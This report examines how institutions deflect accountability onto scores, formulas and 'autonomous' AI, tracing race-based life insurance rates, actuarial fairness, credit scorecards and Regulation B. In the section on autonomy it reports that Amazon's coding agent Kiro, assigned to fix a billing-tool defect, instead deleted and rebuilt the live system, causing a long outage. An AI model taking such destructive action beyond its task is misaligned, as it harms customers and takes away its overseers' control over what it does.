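# How calling AI systems autonomous shifts institutional accountability

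## Accountability, objectivity and autonomy

Insurers, banks, courts and government offices often use a table, score or formula to make decisions about people. An insurer looks up an applicant's risk class. A lender or a judge may consult a risk score, a number computed from recorded traits that estimates the chance of an event such as death, default or rearrest. Someone who complains about the result may be told that it came from the number. In the 2020s organisations also began to hand work to AI agents, which are AI models given tools and permissions to carry out tasks over many steps. When an agent does damage, the company behind it can make an autonomy claim, meaning it says that the AI system, and not the people who built or used it, was the source of the act.

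Both replies direct attention away from the people in charge. Whether the replies are equivalent depends on what those people owed, and to whom. Answering that requires a fairly strict definition of accountability.

### Actor and forum

The word "accountability" is easy to use loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and proposed a narrower definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

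Under these conditions, transparency alone is not accountability, because a company can publish a formula without any particular body having to examine it. Control is too broad, because a ministry can steer an agency with orders and budgets without asking it to justify anything. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The obligation can also be informal, so he counts press conferences and voluntary audits. A firm that says it "takes accountability seriously" is using the word in another sense. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. The second sense is the one that matters for comparing scores with agents.

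Accountability is easy to confuse with moral responsibility, liability and blame. Suppose a lender turns down an applicant because its software mixed her up with a namesake who once defaulted. The programmer who wrote a careless matching rule may be morally responsible, meaning that others could fairly criticise the programmer for it. The lender may be liable, meaning that it must by law pay for the harm or otherwise answer for it. The clerk who delivers the news gets the blame, in the ordinary sense that the applicant is angry with the clerk. The lender is accountable if a regulator can make it explain the refusal, question the explanation and act on it. Any of the four can be present without the others. For example, the clerk is blamed but is neither at fault nor liable, and a regulator could obtain a full account from the lender even where no court would award damages.

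In large organisations it is hard to tell who is responsible for an outcome, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Many people handle each policy, committee members leave before anyone can see how their ideas worked out, and the organisation's conduct ends up as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by holding the person at the top to account, by holding every member answerable, or by weighing what each individual did. It can also treat the organisation itself as the actor, as courts and administrative bodies often do, which spares them the search for a guilty individual. The same reasoning applies to software. If a forum can hold a firm to account for the collective result, it is a poor defence for the firm to say that nobody there decided it, even when that is true.

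The defence is stronger before the forum begins to judge conduct. Accountability mostly comes after the event, so the forum must first settle what happened and who caused it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says the process includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". If an institution persuades the forum that a formula or a machine was the cause, it has won much of the argument before anyone asks for a justification.

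### Mechanical objectivity

Formulas persuade people partly because of an ideal of objectivity that took hold in nineteenth-century science. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces this change through scientific atlases, the picture books from which botanists, anatomists and others learned what to look for. Earlier atlas makers picked typical or ideal specimens and were proud of their judgement. Their successors came to see that judgement as a temptation, and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments to keep their own theories and tastes out of the images. American Scientist's review of *Objectivity*, the two historians' later book, gives the example of snowflakes, which eighteenth-century artists drew as symmetrical, although collections of photographs show that real ones never are. The camera did not create the ideal of objectivity, however, and the review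 stresses that Daston and Galison refuse to equate the two.

Daston and Galison named this ideal "mechanical objectivity". In its general form, it means reaching results by fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgment. Machines appealed because they had no mind. Their inability to judge was an advantage, since it offered what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will".

Makers of photographic atlases still had to choose which specimen to photograph and from what angle. Daston and Galison find that late-nineteenth-century atlas makers met these choices with anxiety and denial, whereas their predecessors had made them openly. An institution that uses a risk score must also choose a cut-off, the score at which its decision changes. Neither more data nor flawless arithmetic can remove this choice, because it depends on how the institution weighs one kind of mistake against another.

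Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials usually don't want to give up their judgement. He restated the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), describing impersonal rules as a response to distrust. People with secure standing can rely on their experience and their word, but people suspected by rivals, courts or legislators need a procedure that looks the same whoever carries it out.

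Porter uses American accountants as one of his cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that figures alone are misleading, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely lost the argument. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything. Porter defines an elite as people who may use discretion in matters of public interest, so he reads the accountants' attachment to routine as a mark of low rank. But he doubts that their discretion ever went away, and writes that "many surreptitious acts of judgment" lie behind the appearance of routine computation.

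Porter's other case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. For years it worked within a patronage system, in which congressmen wanted projects for their districts and did not check the calculations closely. In 1936 Congress required that the benefits of a flood-control project exceed its costs. Around the same time, spending rose steeply and drew opposition from power companies, which objected to public dams, and railroads, which objected to public canals. The Corps then fought another federal dam builder, the Bureau of Reclamation, for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Such fights led to uniform methods, with economists to apply them, and left the agencies less freedom. Porter calls the economists' position "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".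 He had already made the general point in *Trust in Numbers*, where he described quantification as a way of making decisions without seeming to decide.

Applying Porter's thesis to insurers and banks requires a qualification, because they hardly look weak to the people they turn away. Porter describes weakness before a forum. The Corps was exposed to Congress and rival agencies, and the accountants to regulators and courts. A lender can be weak before its regulator but powerful over its applicants, and it may use the same score to justify itself to both.

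### Blame avoidance and accountability sinks

Political scientists have described officials who give up discretion voluntarily, unlike Porter's officials, who have it taken from them. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore use familiar tactics such as scapegoating and passing the buck, but they also surrender discretion, even where it would have let them claim credit.

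In *Governing by Numbers*, Nikolas Rose notes that governments use complex indices to calculate benefit rates and determine when they rise, and that such numbers are presented as "automatic technical mechanisms for making judgements". For example, a minister who ties pensions to an index gives up the credit for announcing a rise, but can attribute a small rise to the index.

In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood finds blame avoidance at every level of government, both in how officials spin events and in how they design their organisations. He argues that blaming can help to pin down responsibility and that some avoidance is benign. Attempts to avoid blame also do not reliably protect officials. After a disaster, people may well blame an official for following the routine when anyone could see that it was going wrong.

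The best-known recent name for the result is "accountability sink", from the writer and former bank regulator Dan Davies. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), an interview about his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, he defines it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, gives the example of a hotel where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve a balance sheet. When a guest arrives and the room isn't ready, the clerk can only offer a voucher, and the guest has no way to reach the executive. Davies says a sink must "break a link", so that the experience of the person affected never gets back to the people who run the system.

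An accountability sink can form without anyone intending it. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a couple who end their quarrels over the dishes by taking alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their week. Davies tells Salon that he set out to write about how bad managers were, but changed his mind when he realised that no modern economy could run if individuals had to take personal responsibility for every decision. A judge who follows the written law instead of a private hunch also hands the decision to a rule, and people want judges to do this. Davies is more critical of governments that blame the bond market for political choices.

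In these cases Davies looks for a human owner of the decision, while Bovens is content with an organisation that has to answer for it. By Bovens's standard, the hotel chain could be fully accountable for the unmade room even if no one traced the decision to the executive, so long as some forum could question the chain. Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This is fair to the clerk, but taken literally it would reward an institution for giving up its power to change decisions, for example by buying a score from a supplier and promising never to override it. A forum can still ask the institution to justify that choice.

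### Two senses of autonomy

If older scores help an institution, they do so because people think the scores have no will of their own. Calling an AI system autonomous instead credits it with something like a will. But "autonomous" has two unrelated meanings, which Medsker and Virmani (2026) set out in *The accountability vacuum*. Engineers call a system autonomous when it can choose and carry out steps without a human directing each one. Moral philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant mean self-government, the capacity of a rational being to act on principles that it has reflected on and endorsed. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy in the engineering sense. Autonomy in the Kantian sense is the basis of moral responsibility, and Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system has it.

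Critics object that speakers slide from the engineering sense of "autonomous" to the moral one. "The agent acted autonomously" is true in the engineering sense, but listeners who hear it in the moral sense think they have a complete explanation and a culprit, so they stop asking who set the agent's permissions, who trained it and who approved its use. Philosophers call it agency laundering when people obscure their own responsibility behind a technology in this way. Some philosophers also think that machines can leave a real responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

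People choose an AI agent's training process and permissions, but it doesn't follow that anyone chose, or could have foreseen, a particular thing the agent did. Medsker and Virmani, who are campaigning for reform, therefore overstate the case when they write that what looks like a machine's decision always results from objectives and constraints that humans chose. By their own account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a billing tool in December 2025, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, causing a thirteen-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called the outage "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad, and did not say that the agent had acted on its own. Medsker and Virmani see the engineer as a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system that the human barely controlled. They may be right, but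 a company that wants to protect its product has reason to deny that the product decided anything, so calling the system autonomous may not always suit the company.

### A test in four parts

A score or an autonomy claim has shifted accountability away from an institution when four things are true:

1. A human choice shaped the outcome.
2. A claim about the number or the machine hid that choice.
3. The forum accepted the claim, or the claim blocked it from getting an account.
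4. The cost fell on someone other than whoever made the choice.

The first part requires only that a choice shaped the outcome, so it can be met even when an agent does something nobody foresaw. The second can be met without deceit, since an actuary or an engineer may sincerely believe that the data determined the outcome, and a single press release can be enough. The third is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence of how a court, a regulator, a legislature or the public responded to the claim. A claim that a court dismisses has not shifted accountability. Under the fourth, an institution that hides its choice but pays for the damage has still avoided explaining itself, though it has not made others bear the cost.

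The Corps of Engineers clearly meets the first two parts. Someone had to choose an interest rate and a freight traffic forecast, and the final benefit-cost ratio did not show those choices. If the figures made a poor project look good, taxpayers bore the cost. The record on the third part is mixed. Congressional committees seldom probed the numbers, and according to Porter, the Corps's opponents seldom won. But they turned cosy hearings into unfriendly ones and made the Corps explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. After that, the agency found its discretion very hard to defend.

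A fixed rule can also make a decision easier to contest, and any fair use of the test has to look for that too. Discretion also harms people. In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Porter, the worry is that officials who are free to decide may favour the suffering of people near to them, which is especially bad for anyone likely to be seen as different. Someone refused under a written rule can at least check whether the official applied it correctly, and can challenge the rule itself if it is bad. That only works if the person can find out what the rule is and has somewhere to complain. The railroads had both, and could ask the Corps which interest rate it had used. They would have had much less to ask about an engineer's opinion that the river needed a dam.

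## How insurers presented their risk classes as facts

Opponents of a dam could at least ask about the interest rate behind its benefit-cost ratio. In life insurance, the most important choice is which people to count together, and the insurer makes it before there are any numbers to ask about.

### From a mortality table to a price

A mortality table starts with a large number of people of the same age and records how many die each year. Dividing one year's deaths by the number alive at the start of that year gives the death rate for that age. To price a one-year policy, an actuary multiplies the death rate by the benefit, adjusts for interest, and adds a margin for expenses and bad luck. A lifelong policy with a fixed premium takes more arithmetic, because the expected premiums over the remaining years, discounted for interest, have to cover the expected benefit.

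Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 people for a year, each for 100,000, with no interest or costs. Half belong to group A, with a death rate of 1.0%, and half to group B, with a death rate of 1.4%. The insurer can expect 24 deaths and 2.4 million in claims. If it prices the groups separately, members of A pay 1,000 each and members of B pay 1,400. If it pools them, everyone pays 1,200. The insurer collects 2.4 million either way, and its choice of pricing does not affect who dies.

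The insurer doesn't have to use these two groups, either. The same 2,000 people might also divide equally into non-smokers, with a death rate of 0.8%, and smokers, with a death rate of 1.6%. The total is still 24 deaths, but a non-smoker from group B now pays 800 instead of 1,400. All of these price lists are accurate, in the sense that each class's premiums match its claims. If a woman in group B asks why she pays 1,400, the insurer can truthfully answer that 1.4% of her group die each year, but that doesn't explain why it put her in that group.

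Krippner (2024), in *Gendered Market Devices*, a sociological study of American insurance, explains why the data cannot determine the right risk classes. The factors that affect a person's risk are practically endless. Insurers want classes narrow enough that the members are alike but large enough to give reliable death rates, and many schemes meet both aims tolerably well. In 1899 New York banned life insurers from distinguishing between "individuals of the same class and equal expectation of life", and other states copied the wording, but the statute never defined a class. After a 1955 report for the state insurance commissioners approved different rates for large and small policies, companies created so many new classes that one executive feared there would eventually be one for each policyholder.

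Actuaries have sometimes stressed how much judgement their work takes. Porter gives the example of a British parliamentary committee that investigated life insurance offices in 1853, hoping to find standard figures that the public could use to tell sound offices from unsound ones. The actuaries who testified said that no fixed rule would do, because a skilled person had to interpret each office's circumstances. When the committee asked about the accuracy of financial reports, one witness, Samuel Ingall, replied that the best security was character. The actuaries wanted to keep the government from dictating their methods, so it suited them to say that figures alone could not show whether an office was sound. Thirty years later, American insurers also wanted to keep legislators out of their business, but their allies argued the opposite.

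### Race-based rates

In the 1870s Prudential, Metropolitan Life and John Hancock began selling "industrial" insurance, small burial policies that agents sold door to door to working-class families for a few cents a week. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) finds that rates at first varied by age but not by race. In March 1881 Prudential told its agents that Black adults would get a third less cover than white adults for the same premium, and that insuring a Black child would cost five cents a week. It gave "excessive mortality" as the reason. The cut in adult cover was equivalent to a 50% higher price, as a book review from the American Academy of Actuaries points out. Metropolitan, which had stopped insuring Black people, began again later that year, also at two-thirds of the white benefit.

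Katzenstein's University of Chicago dissertation follows the campaign against these rates. It quotes T. McCants Stewart, a Black lawyer in New York who had received a letter from an officer of another company, the Equitable, inviting him to buy a policy. When the officer came to Stewart's office and saw him, he explained with much embarrassment that he couldn't offer a white man's rate.

In 1884 Julius Chappelle, the only Black member of the Massachusetts House, introduced a bill to ban separate life insurance rates by race. The chairman of the insurance committee replied that this was "a matter of business". A senator called the higher Black death rate an indisputable fact that the legislature could not change, whatever its cause. Chappelle's side answered the statistics on past deaths by arguing that Black Americans could achieve equality in the future, according to *The Long History of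 Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020), which draws on *How Our Days Became Numbered*, Bouk's history of life insurers' use of statistics. The bill passed, and several other northern states soon passed similar laws.

John Tarbox, the Massachusetts insurance commissioner, still complained in 1887 that the law "forbids a proper distinction". He thought equal rates would be right if Black and white people lived equally long, but since they didn't, he said, equal rates made white policyholders pay more than their share. Katzenstein notes that people on Tarbox's side disagreed about why Black people died younger. Some thought the cause was biological and permanent, while others blamed circumstances and expected the difference to disappear, but they agreed that Black policyholders should pay for the difference.

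Tarbox was right that a pooled price moves money between groups. In the example, each member of group A pays 200 more than the group's claims require. But money also moves within every class. Even if the insurer separates A from B, the non-smokers in A still help pay for the smokers' claims. Insurers could have objected to any of these transfers, but chose to object to the one between A and B.

The best evidence that insurers had a choice is that they ignored a similar gap in mortality between men and women. Heen cites Metropolitan's own figures for its industrial policyholders from 1911 to 1916. Between the ages of 35 and 44, Black men's death rate was 20% above white men's, but white men's was more than 72% above white women's. The company priced by race and not by sex, and white men were the standard customers despite their higher death rate than white women. At some ages the racial gap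 was larger (54% against 38% between 25 and 34), so the figures do not show that race was irrelevant to mortality, but they do show that something besides mortality determined which gaps affected prices.

In *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896), Prudential's statistician Frederick Hoffman reported that Black death rates were nearly twice as high as white ones in most age groups. He attributed this to inborn racial traits and a "low state of morality", and predicted that the race would die out. Prudential had already been using race-based rates for fifteen years, so his theory cannot have been the original reason for them. Heen also points out that Hoffman later linked cancer and tuberculosis in the general population to social and environmental conditions, but did not explain Black mortality in the same way. His conclusions also reached doctors through *Race and Mortality*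 (1902), a notice for medical readers that repeated his opinion that equal rates would be "the height of folly".

The state laws achieved less than their supporters had hoped. The Massachusetts law required an insurer that rejected a Black applicant to provide, on request, a doctor's certificate that the reason was health, not colour. But no state could make a company look for Black customers. Metropolitan told its agents not to solicit them in states with bans, and Prudential stopped soliciting them anywhere. In 1894 Metropolitan went back to equal premiums but demanded a full medical examination of every Black applicant. In 1907, when new tables again showed a gap, it introduced separate plans for "substandard" lives. It paid agents no commission for issuing a standard policy to a Black person. Bouk concludes in *The Requirements of Risk* that the insurers' "logic of difference" survived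 the laws and eventually undermined them.

The statistics failed to persuade the Massachusetts legislature, and the companies responded by moving the decision to where legislators would have more trouble seeing it. John Hancock apparently never had separate rates. According to an actuary who testified for the company in a lawsuit settled only in 2009, it did not solicit Black customers, or pay commission on their policies, until about 1953. That practice was harder to attack than a printed rate table, which Chappelle could quote.

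Metropolitan equalised its industrial benefits in 1948, under pressure from civil rights groups and a trade union, and by the early 1960s the industry had a single table for all races. Yet Heen finds that significant differences in death rates lasted through the 1950s. A 1939 report to the insurance commissioners had put Black mortality among industrial policyholders at 83% above white mortality on average. Heen attributes equalisation mainly to the Second World War, the civil rights movement and the rejection of biological theories of race. Falling death rates also helped, because companies could equalise prices while cutting them for everyone. Some of the old policies stayed in force for decades. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders who had been paying up to a third more than white customers for small policies.

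### Actuarial fairness

Life insurers began pricing by sex in the mid-1950s, although they had known for decades that women lived longer. Krippner describes this as a way to win customers. Companies attracted women with a "female discount" and could make up the cost by charging higher rates on small policies, which women bought more often than men.

In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist groups attacked insurers for using neighbourhood and sex to classify risk. The industry replied with "actuarial fairness", which Ochigame defines as the idea that each person should pay for her own risk. Insurers promoted the idea in advertisements and presented risk classification as an objective calculation too technical for activists to judge. The historian Caley Horan describes this history in *Insurance Era* (2021). According to Deborah Dinner's Jotwell review of the book, Horan thinks the concept gave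 market pricing a moral tone because it implied that some people deserved to pay less for security than others.

The non-smoker in group B will die only once, so nobody can observe "her own risk" as a death rate. Her risk is 1.4%, 0.8% or 1.2%, depending on whether the insurer classes her by group, by smoking or not at all. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. An insurer can reduce the problem by using more information, but then it needs enough people who share all the same traits to calculate a reliable rate.

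Many insurers probably believed what they said. Krippner takes their arguments at face value and traces them to friendly societies, working-class clubs whose members paid equal amounts into a common box to help the sick and bury the dead. Because everyone paid the same, the societies admitted only people whose circumstances seemed similar. Modern insurers also have a common fund, and if one customer pays too little, the others have to pay more. Insurers therefore call price differences "fair" discrimination when they match differences in cost, and "unfair" when they don't. This view of fairness is coherent, but insurers can use it to judge prices only after someone has drawn the classes.

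Some critics proposed different classes. Patrick Butler, who ran the insurance project of the National Organization for Women, worked on a case against State Farm in Pennsylvania. The organisation argued that sex was a proxy for mileage. Women had fewer accidents because they drove less, and when an insurer charged men and women over 25 the same, a woman who drove little paid no less for it. Classing drivers by mileage would have served the insurers' own principle at least as well.

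Feminists nevertheless failed to get a federal law requiring equal rates for men and women. Horan thinks they lost partly because they disputed the statistics but accepted the industry's principle, instead of arguing for sharing risk. MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly Fair Algorithms Can Perpetuate Discrimination* makes the same criticism. The Jotwell review's scepticism is reasonable, since Congress was unlikely to accept an argument for solidarity at the height of the Reagan era. Boston Review's *Our Insurance Dystopia* points to another obstacle, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left insurance regulation to the states. The Massachusetts campaign also counts against Horan's explanation. According to Katzenstein, Chappelle's allies won there without ever disputing that people should pay for their own risk. They objected to the companies' power to define that risk without public supervision.

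*The Shifting Rhetoric of Insurance Denial* describes how underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure, once openly told stories about which applicants lacked the right character. When state legislatures began to demand statistics, underwriters kept making such judgements but expressed them in statistical language. The article calls the result "the myth of the actuary".

### Manhart, Norris and Test-Achats

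Women had more success in court, in two cases about pensions. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees contribute almost 15% more to their pensions than men on the same pay, because women live longer on average and so collect for more years. In *Manhart* (1978) the US Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled against the department. It reasoned that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination, protects individuals, and that many women do not outlive the average man. The department's defenders objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that subsidies are normal in group insurance. Unmarried workers, for example, help pay for married workers' pensions, and nobody had considered that inherently unfair.

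In *Norris* (1983), the employer had not drawn up the tables itself. Arizona let its employees choose a retirement plan from several outside companies, but every company that offered a lifelong monthly pension paid women less than men for the same contributions. The companies had set the terms, and the wider market used similar tables. The Court still held the state responsible because it had selected the companies and its employees could use the scheme only through them. The ruling is an important precedent for institutions that buy their numbers from a supplier.

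Neither ruling covered insurers that sell directly to individuals, and Heen notes that pricing by sex remained common outside employment. The Court also declined to order retroactive repayment, partly because it worried about the stability of pension funds.

The European Court of Justice went further in *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer association. A 2004 EU directive had required equal premiums for men and women, but it let member states keep exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that EU legislators had decided to treat men and women as comparable for this purpose, and that a permanent exception contradicted their decision. It did not find that the statistics were wrong or that classing people by sex was always arbitrary. Although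 this reasoning was fairly narrow, it meant that insurers could no longer justify charging men and women different premiums just by showing that their statistics were accurate.

### Adverse selection and solvency

Insurers' best defence is that customers can leave. Suppose the company in the example charges everyone 1,200, and half of group A either drop their insurance or find a rival that will cover them for 1,000. The company now has 1,500 customers paying 1.8 million in premiums, but it can expect 19 deaths and 1.9 million in claims. It has to raise the price to about 1,267, which may cause more of group A to leave. This process, which economists call adverse selection, can continue until only group B remains, paying 1,400. A company that reacts too slowly may be unable to pay claims, which hurts everyone it covers. Tarbox had solvency in mind when he wrote that the "science and safety"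 of life insurance depend on a safe estimate of how long people will live.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on low-risk customers noticing that they are overpaying and caring enough to leave. If the law bans every company from charging separate prices, no rival can offer them a cheaper class, although they may still buy less insurance. Drivers have less freedom to leave, since the law generally requires them to have some cover.

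Adverse selection gives an insurer a reason to use any information that predicts claims, especially if competitors are using it, but not a reason to use race or sex in particular. Metropolitan survived for decades without charging white men more than white women for industrial policies, presumably because no large competitor was luring the women away. In 1948 it equalised benefits across races despite a large gap in mortality. Adverse selection may well have made some classes hard to give up, but these examples make it unlikely that insurers needed the racial ones to stay solvent.

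*Premium Justice* defends risk-based pricing on grounds of equality. It measures what customers gain from insurance as the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay. If everyone would pay up to 20% more than their group's expected claims, cover is worth 1,200 to a member of group A and 1,680 to a member of group B. With separate prices, they gain 200 and 280. With a pooled price of 1,200, the member of A gains nothing and the member of B gains 480. Separate prices therefore share the benefits of insurance more equally, which critics of risk-based pricing tend to overlook. But this calculation takes the death rates as given. Where discrimination has itself shortened people's lives, an actuarially fair price can perpetuate the discrimination, as the American Academy of Actuaries review acknowledges.

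An insurer that uses either defence must admit that it chose its classes and explain why the alternatives would be worse. A regulator can test that explanation, for example by checking how many customers left after a ban. The Massachusetts senator who called the death rate an indisputable fact gave his colleagues no such explanation to test.

Legislators can also choose the classes themselves. *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* notes that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, limits the factors in health premiums to five, including age, location and tobacco use. Other kinds of insurers can use far more, including credit-based insurance scores and consumer data from outside suppliers. In 2024, New York's financial regulator told insurers that a supplier's trade secrets did not excuse them from explaining a decision. A 2021 Colorado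 law prohibits unfair discrimination through outside data and algorithms. The state's regulator first applied detailed rules on oversight and documentation to life insurers, then extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. The law still allows a model to affect one race more than another if the difference is reasonably related to insurance losses and costs, so insurers there can continue to defend a price as accurate.

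## How the law came to certify credit scores

In the 1970s, American lenders told Congress that their statistics were objective and that lawmakers should leave them alone, much as the insurers' allies had told the Massachusetts legislature. Congress refused, but the rules that followed define what makes a credit score sound, and a lender whose score meets that definition may treat applicants in ways that a loan officer may not.

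### From the loan officer to the scorecard

Lenders used to rely on a loan officer's opinion of an applicant's character. CEME's *‘Creditworthy’ by Josh Lauer*, a review of Lauer's history of American consumer credit, describes the book as showing that trust and integrity remained central to lending as technology changed. The first scoring systems still took character into account. Firms gave points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, and lent to anyone whose total passed a threshold. Kiviat (2019), citing Lauer, notes that the designers picked some of these traits because they thought they indicated moral fibre.

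*Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes the company that turned scoring into a product. William Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers, founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. They later wrote to fifty large lenders about using statistics to choose customers and got one reply, from the finance company American Investment. By 1958 American Investment had the first commercial scorecards. Each was a sheet of cardboard on which a clerk looked up the applicant's answers, wrote down the points for each and added them up. The designers avoided multiplication because the clerks had no calculators.

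To build a card, an analyst chose a few branches that the lender's managers considered representative and pulled old files. Each file had to show the applicant's answers on the day of the application and the state of the account some time later. The analyst then sorted the accounts into good and bad. Depending on the lender, an account could count as bad after one missed payment, two in a year, or three months without any payment. A good account could also turn bad if the analyst checked it a few months later. In *What Lenders See*, her dissertation on the company, Poon (2012) describes how local housewives, earning from seven cents a file, translated handwritten ledgers into codes for punch cards. They told her that this took a good deal of interpretation because every lender kept its records differently.

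Next the analyst looked for answers that separated the good accounts from the bad. Montgomery Ward, a large retailer that used Fair Isaac's cards, gave Congress an example in which 90% of good accounts but only 20% of bad ones belonged to home owners. Suppose a lender has 900 good accounts and 100 bad ones. Home owners would hold 810 of the good accounts and 20 of the bad ones, a default rate of about 2%. Everyone else would hold 90 good accounts and 80 bad ones, a default rate of 47%. Home ownership would therefore earn a lot of points, while a trait that was equally common in both groups would earn none. Fair Isaac used discriminant analysis to weigh many answers at once, so that the total scores separated good accounts from bad as well as possible. The analyst then used the old accounts to calculate the odds of repayment at each total.

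These odds depended on the lender as well as the applicant, because each card came from one company's records. The same person could have different odds at two lenders on the same day. The records also covered only people whom the lender had accepted. Fair Isaac had a method for guessing how rejected applicants would have paid, but Poon finds that the early cards mostly replicated a lender's past choices in finer detail.

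In the 1980s the company began scoring the files of credit bureaus, the firms that collect borrowers' payment histories for lenders. Different lenders could now use the same number, the FICO score, for the same person. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, the turning point came in 1995, when the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided to require a score for every mortgage application.

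### The cut-off

After adding up the points, a clerk compared the total with a cutoff set by the lender's management. The simplest way to set the cutoff is to compare what the lender gains on a good loan, g, with what it loses on a bad one, l. If the chance of default is p, the expected profit is (1 − p)g − pl, which is positive when p is below g/(g + l).

With a gain of 200 and a loss of 1,800, the limit is 200/2,000, or 10%. Suppose a bad loan now costs 3,800, perhaps because the money has become harder to recover. The limit falls to 200/4,000, or 5%. An applicant with a 7% chance of default would get the loan in the first case but not in the second, although nothing about her or the data has changed. If the lender then raised its charges until a good loan earned 400, the limit would rise to about 9.5% and she would qualify again.

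The formula counts only the lender's money. It includes the 200 the lender loses by refusing someone who would have repaid, but not what the applicant loses. Lenders also have aims besides profit on each loan. Poon notes that a company with a new scorecard could lend as much as before with fewer defaults, or lend more at the same default rate. Fair Isaac's statistics showed what each option would cost, and the managers chose between them.

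### Scorecards before Congress

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from considering sex or marital status. Congress soon held hearings on adding race, religion, national origin and age. Older people had many complaints about lenders. A Chicago bank told customers who reached 63 to stop writing cheques against their credit accounts. MasterCharge invited a retired New Jersey couple, the Browns, to apply for a card and then turned them down, although they had $50,000 in securities and owed $50 to Texaco.

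Lenders that used scorecards said they did not reject applicants over a single characteristic. Montgomery Ward's witness testified that each characteristic only added points to a total, and that its weight had to be based on the company's own experience. Trade groups wanted the law to ban refusals based "solely" on a protected trait, which would not have affected scorecards.

This defence is flawed because an applicant just below the cut-off can lose the loan over the points for one trait, even if that trait never decides a case by itself. An official of the Federal Trade Commission told Congress about a scoring system that gave a white applicant seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a Black applicant none. If two applicants differed only in race, one could get credit while the other was refused. The lender, Household Finance, replied that the system was a trial it had dropped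 in 1970.

Bill Fair took the statistical argument further than his customers did. At a Senate hearing in 1978, he said that the law should let him use race, religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He thought that a factor with proven predictive value was by definition not a stereotype. If Congress wanted lenders to favour women or Black applicants, he thought it should say by how much, and lenders would comply, knowing what was required. He was at least candid in wanting the social choice to be open and measurable, while his customers were saying that the scorecard left no such choice to make.

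But Congress had already extended the Act to the other traits in 1976, with no exemption for statistics. Scoring spread anyway, and Poon thinks the Act was a large part of the reason. Lenders feared lawsuits, and a scorecard let them show that they had judged everyone by the same rule. In 1976 the trade magazine *Banking* advised readers who weren't yet scoring to start quickly. Robert Sanderson, a Fair Isaac veteran, told Poon that the Act had been a real benefit to the company. The dam builders Porter describes had turned to uniform methods under similar pressure.

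### What Regulation B certifies

Regulation B carries out the Act. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later took it over. It recognises two ways of evaluating applicants. One is an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system, and everything else is "judgmental". The text, as published by the CFPB, sets four conditions for the first label:

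- The system rests on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, which include limiting bad debts and operating costs.
- Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

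The main privilege that comes with the label concerns age, the only protected trait that a scoring system may use, as the Federal Reserve (2010) explained to Congress. Under Regulation B, a validated system may give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old simply for being 25, but a loan officer may not hold an applicant's age against him directly. She may consider it only when judging something else, such as whether his income will last as long as the loan.

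Even here, the law sometimes overrides the data. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group, whatever the lender's records show. A lender also may not discount income from part-time work, alimony, a pension or public assistance because of group statistics. The CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the version in force since July 2026, says the lender has to look at the applicant's actual circumstances.

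The regulation otherwise concerns procedure. The commentary suggests that a lender check the late-payment rate at each score level, or whether new applicants still resemble those on whom the system was tested. A lender that buys a scorecard must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them, so, like the employer in *Norris*, it cannot leave responsibility for the numbers to its supplier. An examiner can verify all of this but would struggle to verify a loan officer's impressions.

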